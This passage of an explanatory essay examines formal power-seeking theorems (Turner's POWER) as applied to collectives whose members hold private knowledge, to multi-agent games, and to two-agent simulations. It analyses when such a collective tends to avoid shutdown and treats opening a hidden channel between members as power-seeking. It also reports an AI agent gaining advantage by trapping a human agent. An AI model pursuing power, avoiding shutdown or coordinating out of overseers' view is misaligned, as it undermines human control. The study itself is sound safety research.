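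A collective with divided knowledge can therefore match a single optimiser, but that optimiser knows less than the central one and chooses rules for responding to private observations instead of choosing actions directly. Garrido-Merchán credits the underlying reduction to Nayyar and colleagues (2013) and counts the rules. Each rescuer has two possible signals and two doors, so there are 4 rules per rescuer and 16 pairs of rules. If three members each have eight possible private observations and four actions, each member has 65,536 rules, which gives about 280 trillion combinations for a single step.

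These results concern measures over joint histories and actions, while the power-seeking theorems use measures over states. Collectives with the same measure over histories and actions also have the same measure over states. Two kinds of randomisation that give the same set of history measures therefore also give the same set of visit distributions. Khan and Subramanian compare undiscounted probabilities, so this holds at every discount rate.

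When there are no limits on other costs, neither kind of randomisation raises the best achievable return, because a mixture of plans never does better than the best plan in it. The collective's option set can therefore be limited to the visit distributions that its members can produce with deterministic policies based on what each of them knows. This set is enough to calculate the collective's POWER, or to check whether its options on one side contain a copy of those on the other. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for fully observable environments and leave partially observable ones to future work, so the theorems' conditions have to be checked again for this set.

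### Two private bits

An invented example shows that dividing knowledge can remove a power-seeking tendency. Two members share a goal and control a vehicle that can end in l, g1, g2, p1 or p2, and only average reward counts. If they go left, the vehicle ends in l. If they go right, they publicly choose g1 or g2 as their target. Each member then sees a private bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and must guess the other's bit without communicating. If both guess correctly, the vehicle reaches the target. Otherwise, it ends in p1 or p2 with equal probability.

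A central optimiser sees both bits, so it can always reach the target. The pair can reach it at most half the time. Member 1 knows only its own bit and what the members agreed beforehand, and neither of these depends on member 2's bit. Member 1 is therefore correct exactly half the time whatever rule it uses, and the two members can't both be correct more often than that. They succeed half the time if each names its own bit, because both are then correct whenever the bits are equal. If each guesses at random, they succeed only a quarter of the time.

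A shared coin doesn't help, because it is also independent of the bits. A one-way message doesn't help either. If member 1 reveals its bit, member 2 can always name it, but member 1 is still correct only half the time. The collective can match the optimiser only if each member learns the other's bit.

Now suppose one end state has reward −1 and every other state has reward 0. The table gives the average reward for going left and the best average reward for going right.

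| Penalised state | Left | Right, optimiser | Right, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| g1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p1 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| p2 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |

For the optimiser, going right is better under one of the five reward functions and never worse. For the pair, going right is better under one and going left is better under two. The orbit also includes reward functions that penalise a state the vehicle only passes through, but left and right tie under those. The pair therefore has no tendency to go right, even though it always makes the best choice available to it.

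Theorem 6.13 applies to the optimiser because "all time in g1" is a copy of "all time in l" with the labels exchanged. The pair has no such copy. When it aims for g1, the pair can at best spend half its time there on average, with a quarter in each of p1 and p2, and exchanging labels can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one.

The result doesn't depend on the ties in the table. Five different rewards, −100, 0, 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the five end states in 120 ways.

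| Decision-maker | Right is better | Left is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central optimiser | 84 | 32 | 4 |
| Pair | 48 | 68 | 4 |

The large penalty matters because the pair can't go right without risking p1 or p2. The pair has no general tendency to go left either. If one end state has reward 1 and the others 0, right is better for both the pair and the optimiser under four of the five reward functions. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, right is better with probability 0.73 for the optimiser and 0.61 for the pair. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that we can't always rank two options by power, and the pair's choice is an example. Going left guarantees one outcome, while going right offers a choice of gambles, and which is more useful depends on the goal.

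The effect also depends on which side is harder for the members to reach. Suppose the pair also had to name each other's bits to reach l, and ended in p1 or p2 if it failed. Swapping l with g1 would then turn every option on the left into one on the right. The swapping argument needs only a set of visit distributions, regardless of what limits that set, so the pair would again tend to go right.

If l is shutdown and any member can trigger it, dividing knowledge makes carrying on less attractive than it is for an optimiser. If the members have to combine their private information to shut down but not to carry on, dividing knowledge makes carrying on more attractive than it is for an optimiser.

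### Whose options count

The central optimiser's options are those the members would have if they pooled their knowledge, and the coordinator's are those they could have without pooling it. Real members may not achieve even the coordinator's options. Garrido-Merchán notes that when every member sees the full state, the time needed to plan over a fixed number of steps grows polynomially with the number of states and joint actions. With private observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in every case.

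The version of POWER that Turner and colleagues define for imperfect decision-makers allows for this. If pol is the rule that gives the agent's policy for each reward function and discount rate, then for a state s,

POWER_pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) · V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state when the agent follows that policy, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ if it continues to follow it. The average is over reward functions, the agent's actions and the next state. At γ = 1, the formula is a limit. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

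In the environment described earlier, where three end states are easy to reach and two are almost impossible to find, the agent's POWER at the start depends on how much it has learned. The values below are for uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1.

| What the agent knows | What it gets | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | One draw | 1/2 |
| How to reach three end states | The best of three draws | 3/4 |
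| How to reach all five | The best of five draws | 5/6 |

The expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), which gives these values. The environment is the same in all three rows, so the agent gains POWER purely by learning.

For a collective, pol can be the rule that turns a shared reward function into what the members actually do. In the private-bits example, let G be the higher of the rewards of g1 and g2, and let P be the average of the rewards of p1 and p2. With uniform rewards, G averages 2/3 and P averages 1/2. The table gives POWER after the pair has gone right but before it has chosen a target.

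| What the pair does | Average reward for a given G and P | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better target and guesses at random | G/4 + 3P/4 | 0.54 |
| Uses the best rules without communicating | P/2 + max(G, P)/2 | 0.61 |
| Exchanges bits, so it matches the optimiser | max(G, P) | 0.73 |

In the second row, the members fail on purpose if P is higher than G. One member can name its own bit and the other the opposite of its own, so that they are never both correct. Going left has POWER 1/2, so going right leads to more POWER in all three cases.

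The pair can thus gain POWER by agreeing on a convention, which raises it from 0.54 to 0.61, and by exchanging information, which raises it to 0.73. The row that describes the pair's current behaviour is the right one for predicting what it will do now. The last row is also relevant to what the pair might become capable of, particularly if the members could find a way to communicate.

A modeller can include that possibility by adding an action that opens a channel between the members. The pair's own option set then includes everything it could do with the channel. If the pair opens the channel before going right, it reaches a state with POWER 0.73 instead of 0.61. Opening the channel therefore counts as power-seeking under Turner and colleagues' definition, even though it gains the pair no resources.

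### The POWER of individual members

Another approach is to measure each member's POWER separately. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 project that Turner mentored, Stavrianos does this for games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. Each player has a type, which can affect its rewards and which the other players may not know. Given the other players' strategies, a player's POWER is the expected reward it would get from its best response, averaged over the types it might have.

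The main result concerns constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The sum of the players' POWER is at least c, and it equals c exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. This follows because the current strategies earn c in total, and each player's best response earns at least as much as its current strategy. The sum therefore exceeds c unless every player is already making a best response.

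In matching pennies, for example, player 1 gets 1 if the two coins show the same side, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. Suppose both players always show heads. Player 1 wins every time, so its POWER is 1. Player 2 always loses but could win every time by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1, and the sum is 2. If both players toss their coins, neither can win more than half the time, and the sum falls to 1.

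Stavrianos calls the general pattern "power-scarcity". When players improve their strategies, they remove opportunities for others to exploit their mistakes, so the total tends to fall towards c. One reader commented that the result seemed obvious, since better play by one side in such a game leaves less for the others. Turner replied that he was surprised by it, because he had expected the total to be constant whatever strategies the players used. He added that the definition leaves out some kinds of power, such as the advantage a driver gains in a game of chicken by visibly tearing off the steering wheel.

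At the other extreme, Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as it would in the best case. This can't be true for every set of strategies. Garrido-Merchán describes a kind of game with shared rewards in which two players each choose 0 or 1. Suppose they get 10 if both choose 1, 0 if both choose 0 and −5 if they differ. If both choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so each has POWER 0. A central optimiser would choose 1 for both and get 10. The conjecture therefore needs another assumption, such as that the players have already coordinated on their best joint strategy.

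Adding up the members' POWER can therefore overstate or understate the collective's power. In matching pennies, the sum can be twice the total reward available. In the game with shared rewards, it can be zero even though the members could earn 10 by changing their choices together.

Turner's copy of Stavrianos's post now opens with a warning against the misconception that reward functions specify an AI system's goals. Turner compares reward to a learning rate that adjusts how much each piece of training data changes the system. This doesn't affect the theorem, but applying it to trained agents requires knowing what they pursue, which may differ from what they were rewarded for in training.

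### Simulations with two agents

Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to games with many steps. One difficulty is that such a game can have several equilibria, and a player may have different POWER in each. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid this by training two agents one after the other. They first train agent H, which represents a human, to learn an optimal policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions, before agent A has learned anything. They then freeze H's policies and train agent A, which represents a powerful AI, to respond optimally to each of them.

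Each agent's POWER in a state is the value it can expect from there, averaged over pairs of reward functions. In the main experiments, the two agents' rewards are independent, so neither agent's goal gives any information about the other's. The agents move through a maze with 31 open cells, and a state consists of both positions, so there are 961 states. Harris and simonsdsuo calculate each agent's POWER in every state, then the correlation between the two agents' POWER across states. A negative correlation means that states with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

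They repeat the calculation under a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 states.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though the goals are unrelated. The rule weakens the correlation for short-sighted agents because both agents have less POWER when they are adjacent and block each other. In one example without the rule, H's POWER is 0.680 when A is beside it in a corridor and 0.653 when A is at a junction. The rule reverses the order, giving 0.640 when A is beside H and 0.651 when A is at the junction.

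For far-sighted agents, the rule makes the correlation more strongly negative. A has the most POWER in states where it can trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H has much less POWER there. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly as they raised the discount rate above about 0.9, but they don't show the data.

Harris summarises the series as direct experimental evidence that, at least in the settings studied, agents whose final goals don't conflict still tend to compete over the states that help them achieve those goals. The evidence comes from small grids with only two agents, and the order of training favours A, because H never adapts to A's presence. The correlations also describe how much each state is worth to each agent rather than how often A traps H.

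When a collective's members have separate goals, the results suggest that they may compete for position even if those goals are unrelated. The results are less informative about a collective with one shared goal. In earlier runs on a three-by-three grid, Harris gave both agents identical rewards. The two agents then had equal POWER in every state, and H's POWER was higher when A stood in the centre, where A had more moves. With independent rewards on the same grid, H's POWER was lower when A had more moves. So whether one agent benefited from the other's options depended on how closely their goals agreed.

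Both agents in these experiments act on the full state, so the simulations don't show the effect of dividing knowledge. To measure that effect, an experimenter could give both agents the same reward function, let each see only its own position, and compare their joint POWER with that of a single controller that sees both. Harris and simonsdsuo later released POWERplay, an open-source toolkit for studying power-seeking in AI, which might be a starting point.
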